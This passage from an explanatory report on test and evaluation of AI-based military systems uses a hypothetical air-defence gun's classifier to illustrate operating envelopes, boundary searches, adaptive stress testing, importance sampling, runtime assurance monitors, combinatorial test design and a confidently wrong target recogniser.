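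The envelope can also come from the data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes a way to calculate a region that encloses the recorded conditions. For the gun, this would remove untested corners of the box, such as snow at 3,000 metres if no recording contained it. The system may still make errors inside that region. The runway model, for example, made most of its errors on pictures that looked much like its training data.

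A more direct approach is to measure where the model fails and keep the envelope inside that point. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by the British testing company Advai, describes how this works. The testers expose a model to foreseeable difficulties, such as fog or a rotated image, and to small, deliberately chosen changes that a person would not think of. They record the points beyond which the model is likely to fail, and managers use these to limit how the organisation uses the model.

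For the gun, a team might add artificial fog to thousands of helicopter pictures and find that the software stays within its error limit down to a visibility of 2 kilometres but exceeds it at 1.5. The army could then approve the gun for visibility of 2.5 kilometres or more, which leaves a margin. The crew can check the visibility with the airfield's instruments, and the figure comes from tests of this classifier rather than a general opinion of classifiers.

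The figure depends on how the team measured it. If all the pictures showed midday, the limit at dusk might be 4 kilometres, so the team would have to repeat the work for each combination of conditions. Artificial fog may not affect the classifier as real fog does, and the army's retraining could move the failure point in either direction. The method also assumes that performance gets steadily worse as the fog thickens, which isn't guaranteed for a learned model.

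The deliberately chosen changes are even harder to turn into a limit. An army can order its crews not to use the gun in thick fog, but they couldn't follow an order not to use it when a few dozen pixels have an unlucky pattern, because nobody at the airfield could recognise the pattern. Finding such a pattern can justify a wider margin or a different model, but no envelope can exclude the pattern.

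Advai concedes that its testing isn't exhaustive, that experts must keep repeating it, and that the organisation needs people who can judge which failures it is willing to risk. The case study reports no measurements, so we can't tell from it how many failures such limits prevent. Advai also warns that boundaries can be too strict. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues gives some idea of how often strict limits reject correct results. When they used a third monitor, which watched the model's internal signals, together with the envelope check and the comparison with the training data, the share of pictures with undetected errors fell from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent. But the three monitors also rejected correctly read pictures amounting to 31.1 per cent of the whole test set. A pilot who loses the runway detector can land by eye or go around, but if the gun refused to fire that often, the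 airfield would need a second gun.

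## Searching for boundaries in simulation and live trials

Suppose the gun's classifier labels a certain helicopter correctly when visibility is 16 kilometres, and wrongly in fog that cuts visibility to practically zero. At some visibility in between, slightly thicker fog switches the label, and that point is a behavioural boundary. Testers could simulate a pass at every quarter of a kilometre from 0 to 16, which takes 65 runs. Bisection gives them the same precision in far fewer runs. They start at the midpoint, 8 kilometres. If the label is correct at 8, they look for the switch between 0 and 8 and try 4 next. Each run halves the gap, so six runs reduce it to 16 ÷ 2⁶, or 0.25 kilometres.

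If the label switches at 1.9 kilometres, the testers see correct labels at 8, 4 and 2 kilometres and wrong ones at 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the switch must be between 1.75 and 2. Eight more runs would place it within a metre. Reaching the same precision with evenly spaced runs would take 16,001 of them.

*Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) applies the same principle to two conditions at once, such as visibility and distance. The method traces the boundary to within a margin the user sets. On three mathematical functions and a model of an electricity grid, it needed fewer runs than either evenly spaced sampling or the adaptive methods it was compared with.

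Bisection is reliable only if the classifier switches between correct and incorrect labels once across the range. The classifier might also fail between 9 and 11 kilometres, for example because thin haze makes a helicopter's outline look like a drone's. Testers who saw a correct label at 8 kilometres would then search only shorter distances, miss this failure, and report that the gun is reliable down to 2 kilometres. The slow method would catch the problem, since nine of its 65 runs fall between 9 and 11 kilometres.

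Random behaviour causes a different error. Camera noise might make the classifier wrong in one run in 20 at 8 kilometres. If that happens on the first run, the testers search the upper half of the range, get correct labels at every point there, and place the boundary just above 8 kilometres instead of at 1.9. Running each point three times and taking the majority result cuts the chance of this mistake at 8 kilometres from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, but triples the number of runs. *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation* (2026), a study of noisy simulations in clinical statistics, found that a search guided by a statistical model did substantially better than bisection, but still recommends at least 20 repetitions at each point.

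### Adaptive search

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next runs. The engineer Galen Mullins developed one for autonomous vehicles, which Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, sets out in detail. For the gun it would work like this:

1. The testers choose which conditions to vary, over what ranges, and how to score a run.
2. They simulate a small number of passes, say 50, spread over those ranges.
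3. They fit a statistical model that predicts the results of passes they haven't simulated.
4. They use the model to rate thousands of possible new passes, and simulate the ones with the highest ratings.
5. They add the new results, refit the model and repeat until they run out of computer time.
6. They group passes with similar results and look for close neighbours in different groups.

The statistical model can be a Gaussian process, which assumes that passes in similar conditions usually have similar results. For any untested set of conditions x, it gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which grows with the distance from the nearest completed run. Mullins rates each possible run by multiplying the steepness of the prediction by the uncertainty:

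M(x) = |∇μ(x)|^g × σ(x)^v

Here ∇μ(x) is the rate at which the predicted result changes, and the testers set g and v to decide how much each part counts. With both set to 1, three possible runs might compare as follows:

| Visibility | Change in predicted error rate per km | Uncertainty | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 6 km | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 14 km | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The next run is at 6 kilometres. The error rate changes faster at 2 kilometres, but the testers have already made several runs near there. The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Where the model predicts no change in the error rate, the rating is zero no matter how few runs the testers have made nearby, so they could miss a narrow band of errors at 14 kilometres. Testers can guard against this by spreading some runs evenly, regardless of the ratings. In one study of 150,000 runs, Mullins's team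 set aside 30,000 for this purpose.

Gaussian processes also become slow, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. For large studies, Mullins replaces the model with a simpler rule that looks only at the completed runs nearest to x:

M(x) = σ_K(x)^g × d_K(x)^v

In this version, σ_K measures how much the results of the K nearest runs differ, and d_K is the average distance of those runs from x. When the results are labels instead of numbers, the share of pairs of runs that disagree replaces σ_K. If three of the five nearest runs gave "crewed aircraft" and two gave "hostile drone", six of the ten pairs disagree, so the value is 0.6. If all five agree, the value is zero.

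The final grouping produces boundary pairs, which are two nearly identical runs with different results. For example, the system might label a helicopter correctly at a visibility of 1.9 kilometres but mislabel the same helicopter on the same path at 1.8 kilometres. Engineers can study how the small change affected the image, which is more useful than a list of failures.

Mullins tried the method on artificial functions with known boundaries. The nearest-neighbour version covered the whole boundary in fewer than 1,000 runs when there were two conditions, but needed more than 10,000 to cover 90 per cent when there were three. The rival methods covered only about half as much with three conditions. Conditions that have no effect also hamper the search, because they make similar runs look far apart. When Mullins added several of them, the search did little better than spreading the runs evenly,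 until he scaled each condition by its measured influence on the result.

This search also stops working when results are too noisy. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) generated 40,000 simulated missions and ran each one ten times. Small navigation errors could make the same mission succeed in one run and fail in the next. The researchers modelled the boundary as a fuzzy zone in which the chance of a misleading result is one half at the centre and falls on either side along a bell curve. The search worked well when this zone was narrow, but when the zone covered nearly the whole test space, the search spread its runs as evenly as a method that ignores results.

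### RAPT, BEAST and MARGInS

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook refers testers to three tools for this kind of search, the newest of which dates from 2020.

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) came out of Mullins's work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, with Pentagon funding. In its largest published study, a simulated uncrewed submarine had to survey several areas, surface to transmit its data within a time window, avoid obstacles and return before its battery ran out. The team varied 18 conditions, including the tide and the positions of the obstacles. They submitted a million runs with evenly spread conditions and another million with conditions chosen by the adaptive search. Most of the two million runs produced valid results.

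The adaptive search found more of the rare transitions. Pairs on the most common boundary, between a safe but incomplete mission and a total failure, became 20 per cent less frequent, while pairs on each of the other five boundaries became at least 50 per cent more frequent. Precision improved much less, with the two runs in a pair only 4 to 8 per cent closer together. The laboratory had written the submarine's software by hand and deliberately made it decide poorly so that it would fail in varied ways. The study is therefore good evidence that the search can find different kinds of failure, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on a learned classifier that rarely makes mistakes.

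BEAST, short for Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques, is an add-in for the commercial statistics program JMP. Wisnowski, Karl and Ahner developed it after reading a paper on RAPT, because they thought smaller test teams would find RAPT hard to integrate. BEAST compares each run with its five nearest neighbours. If all the results agree, the run is probably not near a boundary. One different result makes a boundary moderately likely, and two or more make it highly likely. The program then bisects each boundary pair by placing a new run halfway between its two members. It places other new runs at random points nearby or in gaps, in case the first round missed a boundary.

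The developers had military vehicles in mind, such as a convoy in which driverless trucks follow one driven by a soldier, but they demonstrated the program on artificial surfaces. One was a plain crossed by two canyons, and two rounds of the search placed the new runs on the canyon walls, as the developers intended. A real convoy would have many more conditions and noisier results.

NASA's MARGInS, short for Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems, has the widest record of use. In *MARGInS*, Davies, Pressburger and colleagues (2014) describe its use in a test of the rocket that would pull the Orion crew capsule away from a failing launcher. The engineers had 10,000 to 100,000 simulated flights with hundreds of variables, far too many to examine by hand. They used MARGInS to sort the flights into classes of behaviour and identify new runs to try near the boundaries between classes.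 This helped them trace an unexpected instability in the thrust, which came partly from real physics and partly from errors in the model.

In work on an adaptive flight-control program, the simulation occasionally produced an invalid number, and engineers couldn't find out why. A model checker, which systematically explores the states a program can reach, ran out of memory. MARGInS could find flights that led to the error but not the faulty step. The team therefore combined the two methods, giving the model checker only the inputs from the moment in those flights when the invalid number first appeared.

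*MARGInS*, a later presentation by He, includes an example much more like the gun. A written rule for a drone-control program prohibited the drone from ever entering a keep-out zone. The search varied speed and bank angle and found combinations in which the drone entered the zone anyway, many of them at high speed. The gun's testers could search in the same way for conditions in which the barrel leaves its sector.

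NASA has also used this family of methods on learned systems. In one case, a neural network imitated the motion of a Boeing 747, and the search gave a clearer outline than random testing did of the region where the network's errors were acceptable. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, extends a related framework to a network that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway from camera images.

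### Successors in 2026

Newer work tries to avoid unnecessary full simulations, which require a lot of computing. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trains a statistical model that requires much less computing to predict how close a drone will come to an obstacle, then runs only the most threatening cases in the full simulator. About 10 per cent of randomly generated cases were critical, compared with 42 per cent of those the model selected. But the model's predictions were poor for missions with flight paths different from those it was trained on. An army that trained such a model on the helicopter routes at one airfield might have to retrain it for another.

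Testers can also save time by not simulating a whole mission for every test. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US Navy's research office, describes a search that builds failures out of partial simulations. It borrows route-planning methods from robotics, which extend many short paths and keep building on the promising ones. The search outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car with a neural network meant to avoid obstacles. For the gun, testers could simulate a helicopter's approach once, save the simulation at the moment a drone appears, and try hundreds of continuations from there.

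### The likeliest path to a failure

A boundary search gives the same attention to a failure that needs a freak combination of events as to one that could happen on any Tuesday. Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure that is most likely to occur. It treats a mission as a series of steps. At each step t, the simulator is in a state s_t and adds a disturbance x_t, such as a gust of wind or a lost radar return, with a known probability. Among all the paths that end in failure, the search tries to find the one with the largest value of:

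log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + log p(x₃ | s₃) + …

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the gun fires at a helicopter if three disturbances occur in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 10. The sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the base-10 logarithms of the three probabilities add up to −3. A single radar fault with a chance of 1 in 100,000 might have the same result, but it scores −5. The testers would fix the sequence of ordinary disturbances first because it is 100 times more likely.

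*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies the method to ships, explains that the search usually relies on an adversarial program that uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances. The program receives more reward for likely disturbances and a heavy penalty if the mission ends without a failure. It needs no access to the internal workings of the system under test.

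Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the first uses of this kind of search. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, researchers obtained prototypes and searched simulations for the most likely near mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines these as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator included models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots, and was too complicated for the search to control each part directly, so the search chose the seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates its random events.

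*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports encounters between two aircraft and among three. It also compares ACAS X with TCAS, the system ACAS X was to replace, by searching for encounters in which one fails and the other doesn't. The researchers gave their findings to the ACAS X developers, who could still change the design. Comparing two systems in this way also suits a system that developers keep retraining. The gun's testers could search for passes that the old classifier handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, even if the new one performs better on average.

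NASA mapped the danger from another direction. He used MARGInS to describe part of the ACAS X safety boundary as an equation:

37.68 × time − Δz + 0.0024 × s² + 128.7 = 0

An engineer can put an encounter's values into such an equation and see which side of the boundary it is on without running the simulator. The equation is an estimate fitted to simulated encounters, so an encounter whose result is close to zero still needs to be simulated.

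The most likely path to failure may be only a small part of the total risk, so a team that fixes only that path may leave most of the risk in place. Suppose the gun's most likely path has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 5,000 other paths each have a probability of one in a million. The other paths add up to 1 in 200, five times the probability of the most likely path.

### How often the failure occurs

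An official deciding whether to field the gun needs to know its total failure rate, which plain random simulation finds slowly. Suppose the gun's software mostly goes wrong when a drone crosses in front of a helicopter whose transponder has failed, which happens in 1 pass in 10,000. Testers would expect to see that situation once in 10,000 random simulations.

Importance sampling makes the rare situation common and then corrects for having done so. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the estimate of the failure rate as:

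μ ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Testers can make a rare dangerous situation more common in simulation, then correct for the change by multiplying each failure by the probability of its conditions in real life divided by their probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weighted failures divided by the number of runs. If the testers raise the situation's frequency from 1 pass in 10,000 to 1 in 2, each failure in it counts as (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000 of a failure. Suppose 10,000 runs produce 100 wrong decisions to fire, all in that situation. The estimated rate is 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 500,000 passes. Random simulation would have needed about 50 million runs to produce as many failures.

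The accuracy of the estimate depends on both p and q. If failed transponders and crossing drones really coincide in 1 pass in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate. And if the altered simulation never includes a helicopter trailing smoke, failures in smoke add nothing to the total, and testers can't tell from the result that they are missing. Lipkis and Agogino also worry that experts who choose q by hand build in their own assumptions about what will fail. Their method combines stress testing with estimation by first using an adversarial program to look for failures, then basing q on what it finds. A review, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), describes another remedy, the cross-entropy method, which adjusts q over several rounds.

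These techniques have recently moved from academic models to commercial products. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system with adaptive stress testing and with a generative model trained to produce failures. Both methods found failures where plain random simulation found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, so that engineers could trace the failures to the truck's perception.

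The review *From Research to Practice* (2026) covers subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For the gun, the stages might be rising levels of the classifier's confidence that a helicopter is a drone. If 1 pass in 10 reaches the first level, 1 in 10 of those reaches the next, and so on through six levels, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At 1,000 runs a level, the estimate takes 6,000 runs. Self-driving car testers who discussed the review with its researchers said they already used similar techniques but found them limited when there were many conditions to vary. Boundary searches have the same limitation.

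*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) aims to certify a failure probability for a whole set of starting conditions by combining importance sampling with a search for the regions where failures occur. Such a certificate is statistical, and guaranteeing how a system will perform would take formal proof. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* points out, stress testing and estimating failure rates can't provide that guarantee because neither covers every possible scenario.

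### When the boundary belongs to the simulator

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they search the simulator instead of the weapon. If the simulated fog is too smooth, the classifier may switch labels at 1.9 kilometres in simulation and at 4 kilometres on the airfield. A powerful search may make this worse, because it targets extreme conditions, where the simulator's errors are likely to be largest. The Orion engineers, for example, found that part of their thrust instability was a fault in the model.

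Supporters reply that the simulation only has to show where to aim the live trials. The Department of Defense warns that boundary searches need sufficiently representative models, and recommends using the results to pick critical areas for real-world testing. RAPT's developers tried this approach in November 2017 with a real underwater drone, about 1.5 metres long, at the Navy's test range in Keyport, Washington.

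The team had time for only 24 runs in the water. They chose five boundary pairs from about 123,000 completed simulations, each pair testing a different decision. Before going to sea, they simulated 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario and found nearby boundaries that the main search had missed.

| What a small change altered in simulation | What happened in the water |
|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle strayed into a forbidden area on the way to a waypoint | It matched the simulation |
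| Whether it gave up on a waypoint near a forbidden area | The decision switched as predicted, but the rest of the route differed |
| How many areas it surveyed before leaving to transmit | Both runs fell on the same side until the team changed the time window |
| Whether it resumed its survey after transmitting | Both runs fell on the same side until the team lowered the starting battery level |
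| Whether it had enough battery to finish after transmitting early | It matched the simulation, in the single attempt the weather allowed |

The tide data the team received bore almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle moved at a different speed than in simulation. These errors shifted the boundaries in a consistent direction but did not remove them. The team had expected such shifts from the variations and had prepared adjusted versions of the two sensitive pairs. Mullins considers the trial a success and describes it as the first study to turn a search of this kind into field tests.

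That seems fair for the decisions the team tested. But the vehicle had no real sonar and its obstacles existed only in software, so the trial did not test perception, which is the gun's weak point. Errors in a simulated current are also easier to correct than errors in simulated images. The team could allow for the current's speed and direction, but two numbers can't describe how simulated snow differs from real snow.

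Trials aimed at predicted boundaries also can't reveal a boundary that is missing from the simulator. If its programmers never thought of wet snow sticking to the lens, searching the simulation won't find that problem. The gun's testers should therefore make some live passes away from the predicted boundaries. If an unknown problem affects a tenth of real conditions, eight passes in randomly chosen conditions have a 57 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. Using all 24 passes this way would raise the chance to 92 per cent but leave none for checking what the simulation found.

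Testers can also compare simulators of different quality, as *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* proposes. They might add artificial fog to stored pictures, then model the whole scene in detail, then fly a helicopter in real fog. If the boundary is at 1.8 kilometres of visibility in the first test, 2.1 in the second and 2.6 in the third, the edited pictures probably make the classifier look better than it is, and the army should allow for that when it sets its limit.

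### Runtime assurance

A live trial near a boundary deliberately brings the system close to failure, so the testers need a way to stop it. In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor takes over when the AI is about to leave its safe limits. The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance because it lets testers explore more aggressively, and because the monitor doesn't depend on how the AI works. If the gun fires live rounds at target drones, a monitor could cut the firing circuit whenever the barrel points off the range, whatever label the AI gives the target.

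For an aircraft, the lowest height at which a monitor can safely step in depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. Suppose an AI is flying a jet towards the ground at 100 metres a second. The monitor and the controls take half a second to respond, during which the jet falls 50 metres. If the jet can then slow its descent by 40 metres a second every second, it needs another 100² ÷ (2 × 40), or 125 metres, to level out. The monitor must therefore act at 175 metres or higher. At 200 metres a second, the same calculation gives 600 metres.

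A fixed limit of 175 metres would let the faster jet crash, while one of 600 metres would end every slow, low run before testers could see what the AI does at 300 metres. The limit has to change with the rate of descent, and in practice with weight, bank angle and the positions of other aircraft too. The Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define such a multidimensional limit and check it in real time. Limits on single quantities leave gaps. Analysis of the XQ-58A found that its limiters passed dangerous combinations of permitted commands. The monitor also uses computing power and needs its own testing. However, engineers can calculate its limits from the physics of flight, which they can't do for a classifier's boundary.

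Interventions also complicate the results. When the monitor takes over at 175 metres, the testers learn that the AI was heading into danger, but not whether it would have pulled up by itself at 170. They should record interventions separately, because counting them as successes would hide the behaviour they were looking for.

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook from Edwards Air Force Base in California, recommends using runtime assurance together with other precautions. It recommends that testers fly the AI on a surrogate, an aircraft that stands in for the one the AI will eventually control, and that they mix real and simulated aircraft, so that a real jet can dodge a simulated missile. It also recommends software with standard interfaces, which make it easier to move the AI from one aircraft to another.

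### AI on the X-62A and other aircraft

The best-known surrogate is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards. Its computers can imitate other aircraft, and the pilots on board can switch off an experimental program and take control. In December 2022, AI agents flew it for more than 17 hours against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Testers varied the starting conditions between engagements. Ryan Hefron, who managed the dogfighting programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

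In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but didn't say which side won.

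By then the programme had made 21 test flights, and its engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Such quick changes let developers correct a difference between simulation and flight within days, but they make the results harder for an evaluator to use, because the 21 flights tested a series of different versions of the software and the final version had flown only a few times.

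In July 2023, neural networks flew the uncrewed XQ-58A for three hours. In Sweden, Saab and the German company Helsing put an AI agent called Centaur in control of a Gripen E fighter for three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the safety pilot when to fire a simulated missile. The first two flights used virtual opponents and the third a real Gripen D. The testers sampled several conditions by varying the starting distances and speeds, but three flights are far too few to trace a boundary.

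The companies and agencies have published flight hours and descriptions of manoeuvres from these trials, but little about where the AI came close to failing. A less impressive trial would be more useful to someone deciding whether to field the gun. For example, a helicopter could make twenty passes in thickening fog while testers compare the predicted switch with the measured one.

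## Varying the conditions of a test

Twenty passes in thickening fog would show how fog affects the gun's classifier. Real passes also differ in light, distance, background and much else, and some failures appear only when several of these take particular values at once. Testers call each condition they vary a factor, and each setting they try a level. To find out whether the gun would fire at a crewed aircraft, they might choose ten factors with four levels each:

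| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Transport helicopter, attack helicopter, air ambulance, light aeroplane |
| Distance | 300, 1,200, 2,100 or 3,000 metres |
| View | Front, side, rear, below |
| Speed | Hovering, 20, 40 or 60 metres a second |
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow, fog |
| Background | Blue sky, cloud, forest, snowy hills |
| Drones nearby | None, one, several, one crossing in front |
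| Transponder | Working, weak, intermittent, failed |
| Camera lens | Clean, dusty, wet, iced |

Ten test conditions with four settings each make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which would take two years to test at one pass a minute, day and night. Testers have to leave most of them out, so they need to state their coverage, which is how much of the space of conditions their tests have sampled, and how they measured it.

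Coverage measures designed for ordinary software are little help in testing an AI classifier. It is more informative to measure how much of the range of conditions the tests cover. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates it as a relatively weak criterion even for hand-written programs. A classifier runs practically the same code on every picture, so a single photograph would bring statement coverage close to 100 per cent.

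### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing settles for less than every combination. In its simplest form, pairwise testing, each level of each factor must appear at least once with each level of every other factor. A list of tests that achieves this is a covering array. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Light | Weather | Transponder |
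|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Working |
| 2 | Day | Snow | Failed |
| 3 | Dusk | Clear | Failed |
| 4 | Dusk | Snow | Working |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. But no test combines dusk, snow and a failed transponder, and the gun might fire at a helicopter only under that combination.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 to cover. A single test covers 45 of them at once. NIST gives the number of tests for exactly this case, along with the number that testers would need if they chose their tests at random:

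| Guarantee | Combinations to cover | Tests in a covering array | Random tests for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 720 | 30 | 145 |
| Every triple | 7,680 | 151 | 914 |
| Every set of four | 53,760 | 657 | 2,256 |

Choosing tests at random works fairly well at first, since 30 tests cover about 86 per cent of the pairs. Most of the other 115 tests are needed to cover the last few pairs.

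The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ × log n, where v is the number of levels, n the number of factors, and t the number of factors tested in combination, so adding levels usually increases it much more than adding factors does. A pairwise array for ten factors with four levels each has 30 tests. Doubling the number of factors raises that to 37, whereas doubling the number of levels raises it to 117. The gun's testers can therefore include a factor they only half suspect, such as a dirty lens, without adding many tests.

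### Why pairs might be enough

The case for pairwise testing rests on studies of real software failures, in which NIST researchers counted how many factors had to take particular values to trigger each failure. In a NASA database system, one factor was enough for 67 per cent of the failures, two or fewer for 93 per cent, and three or fewer for 98 per cent. In a web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, one factor was enough for about 40 per cent, two or fewer for about 70 per cent, and three or fewer for almost 90 per cent. None of the failures in these studies needed more than six factors.

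Because of this pattern, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four- to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect.

This pattern probably does not carry over to a classifier. In hand-written software, a faulty line often runs only when a few "if" conditions are met, such as pressure below 10 and volume above 300, so any test that meets them all will reach it. A classifier has no such lines, and its label might switch only when dusk, snow, distance, a wet lens and a cloudy background coincide, each blurring the helicopter's outline slightly. NIST drew its figures from medical devices, a browser, a server and a database, so the gun's testers shouldn't assume that testing pairs of conditions would expose 93 per cent of its failures.

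### What thirty tests miss

Each test of ten factors contains 120 triples, so 30 tests can cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680 triples, leaving more than half untested.

A covering array can also easily miss failures that happen only some of the time. In 30 tests, a given pair of conditions, such as snow and dusk, comes up about twice. If the gun makes a wrong decision in 1 in 20 passes under those conditions, two passes have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Thirty passes are also far too few to show that the gun meets a limit of 1 wrong decision in 30,000, so testers need to repeat the combinations that matter most.

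The choice of levels can also hide a failure, such as a narrow band of errors around 1,400 metres. NIST advises testers to take levels from the specification, but the classifier has no explicit specification. The results of an adaptive search can partly substitute for one. If the classifier's output switches at 1,900 metres in simulation, the testers should include a distance on each side of that point.

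Some combinations can't occur. For example, a light aeroplane can't hover. If testers cross out the tests that contain impossible combinations, they also lose every other pair in those tests. It is better to give the program that builds the array a list of impossible combinations, so that it puts the other pairs in other tests.

A contractor could truthfully report different coverage figures for the same tests, so officials should ask what was counted. In a NIST example with four on-off factors and four tests, the tests include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of settings, or 79 per cent. But they cover every combination of settings for only two of the six pairs of factors, or 33 per cent.

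The order of events can also matter. The gun may handle a radar restart, a transponder failure, a drone's appearance and a commander's cease-fire command in one order but not in another. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but NIST's sequence-covering arrays include every order of any three of them in 14 tests. Testers can cover both orders of every pair in two tests by running the list forwards and then backwards.

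### Designed experiments and domain randomization

A covering array helps testers find out whether the gun fails. In a designed experiment, statisticians vary factors according to a plan so that they can estimate how much each one changes a result. Imagine 500 simulated passes in each of four conditions, with these rates of wrong decisions:

| | Clear | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 3% |
| Dusk | 2% | 12% |

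The rate is 1 per cent in clear daylight. Snow alone adds 2 percentage points and dusk alone adds 1, but the rate in snow at dusk is 12 per cent, which is 8 points higher than the separate effects would produce if added together. Statisticians call this extra effect of the combination an interaction.

Classical designs often use orthogonal arrays, in which every combination of levels for any two factors appears equally often. This balance lets testers separate the factors' effects, but a suitable array doesn't always exist. NIST (2016) points out that covering arrays exist for any set of factors and are never larger than orthogonal arrays, because they only require each combination to appear at least once.

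Domain randomization began as a way to train models. Developers vary the conditions in a simulator at random, in the hope that the real world will look to the model like one more variation. In the automatic version, which OpenAI used in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, the ranges widen as the model improves. For the gun it might work like this:

1. Training starts in clear air, with visibility fixed at 10 kilometres.
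2. The program regularly checks the classifier at the edge of the current range.
3. If the classifier gets at least 99 per cent of those pictures right, the range widens to include 9 kilometres, then 8, and so on. If it does badly, the range shrinks.
4. The program treats every other factor in the same way.

Testers can use the procedure on a finished classifier by leaving its parameters unchanged and recording where each range stops widening. Random variation is also useful, because simulated passes take few resources to run. In 100,000 passes with randomly chosen levels, any particular combination of five levels turns up about 98 times, while a pairwise array might never include it.

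| Method | What it assumes | Faults it tends to find |
|---|---|---|
| Designed experiment | A few factors matter, and complicated interactions are small | Steady losses of accuracy, such as more errors in snow |
| Covering array | A few factors trigger each failure, and the failure happens nearly every time | Definite faults in unusual combinations, such as a frozen display |
| Domain randomization | The simulator contains the conditions that matter | Failures that need many factors at once, if they aren't too rare |

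The gun's testers could sensibly use all three methods. Random variation suits testing the classifier in simulation, where many runs are possible. A 30-test array suits testing the complete gun on a range, where each pass costs money and many faults lie in ordinary software. A designed experiment can then measure the effects of the two or three factors that turned out to matter. If the developers trained the classifier by domain randomization, the testers should use a different simulator, because anything the developers' simulator leaves out would otherwise be missing from both the training and the tests.

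### The target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, first reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence implied an accuracy of 90 per cent.

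In the original account, the 25 per cent was the program's accuracy with a different sensor that had a different view. Later retellings have made the claim stronger, and Military Times describes the figure as accuracy "in real conditions". Simpson's figure was also rough, and the account does not say how many images the program had been given.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show which of them caused the poor performance. Two levels of each factor would make only eight combinations, few enough to test them all. If the angle alone was the cause, the Air Force could collect more overhead pictures or forbid using the system on overhead views. A problem with the new sensor would need a different remedy. Simpson himself attributed the poor performance to training on the wrong data.

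The misplaced confidence is more worrying than the errors, as Simpson also thought. The gun in the earlier example fires when its classifier is at least 90 per cent confident. With a classifier like this one, three out of four labels that meet this threshold could be wrong. Testers should therefore compare stated confidence with actual accuracy in each condition, because a model whose confidence is accurate in summer may be overconfident in snow.

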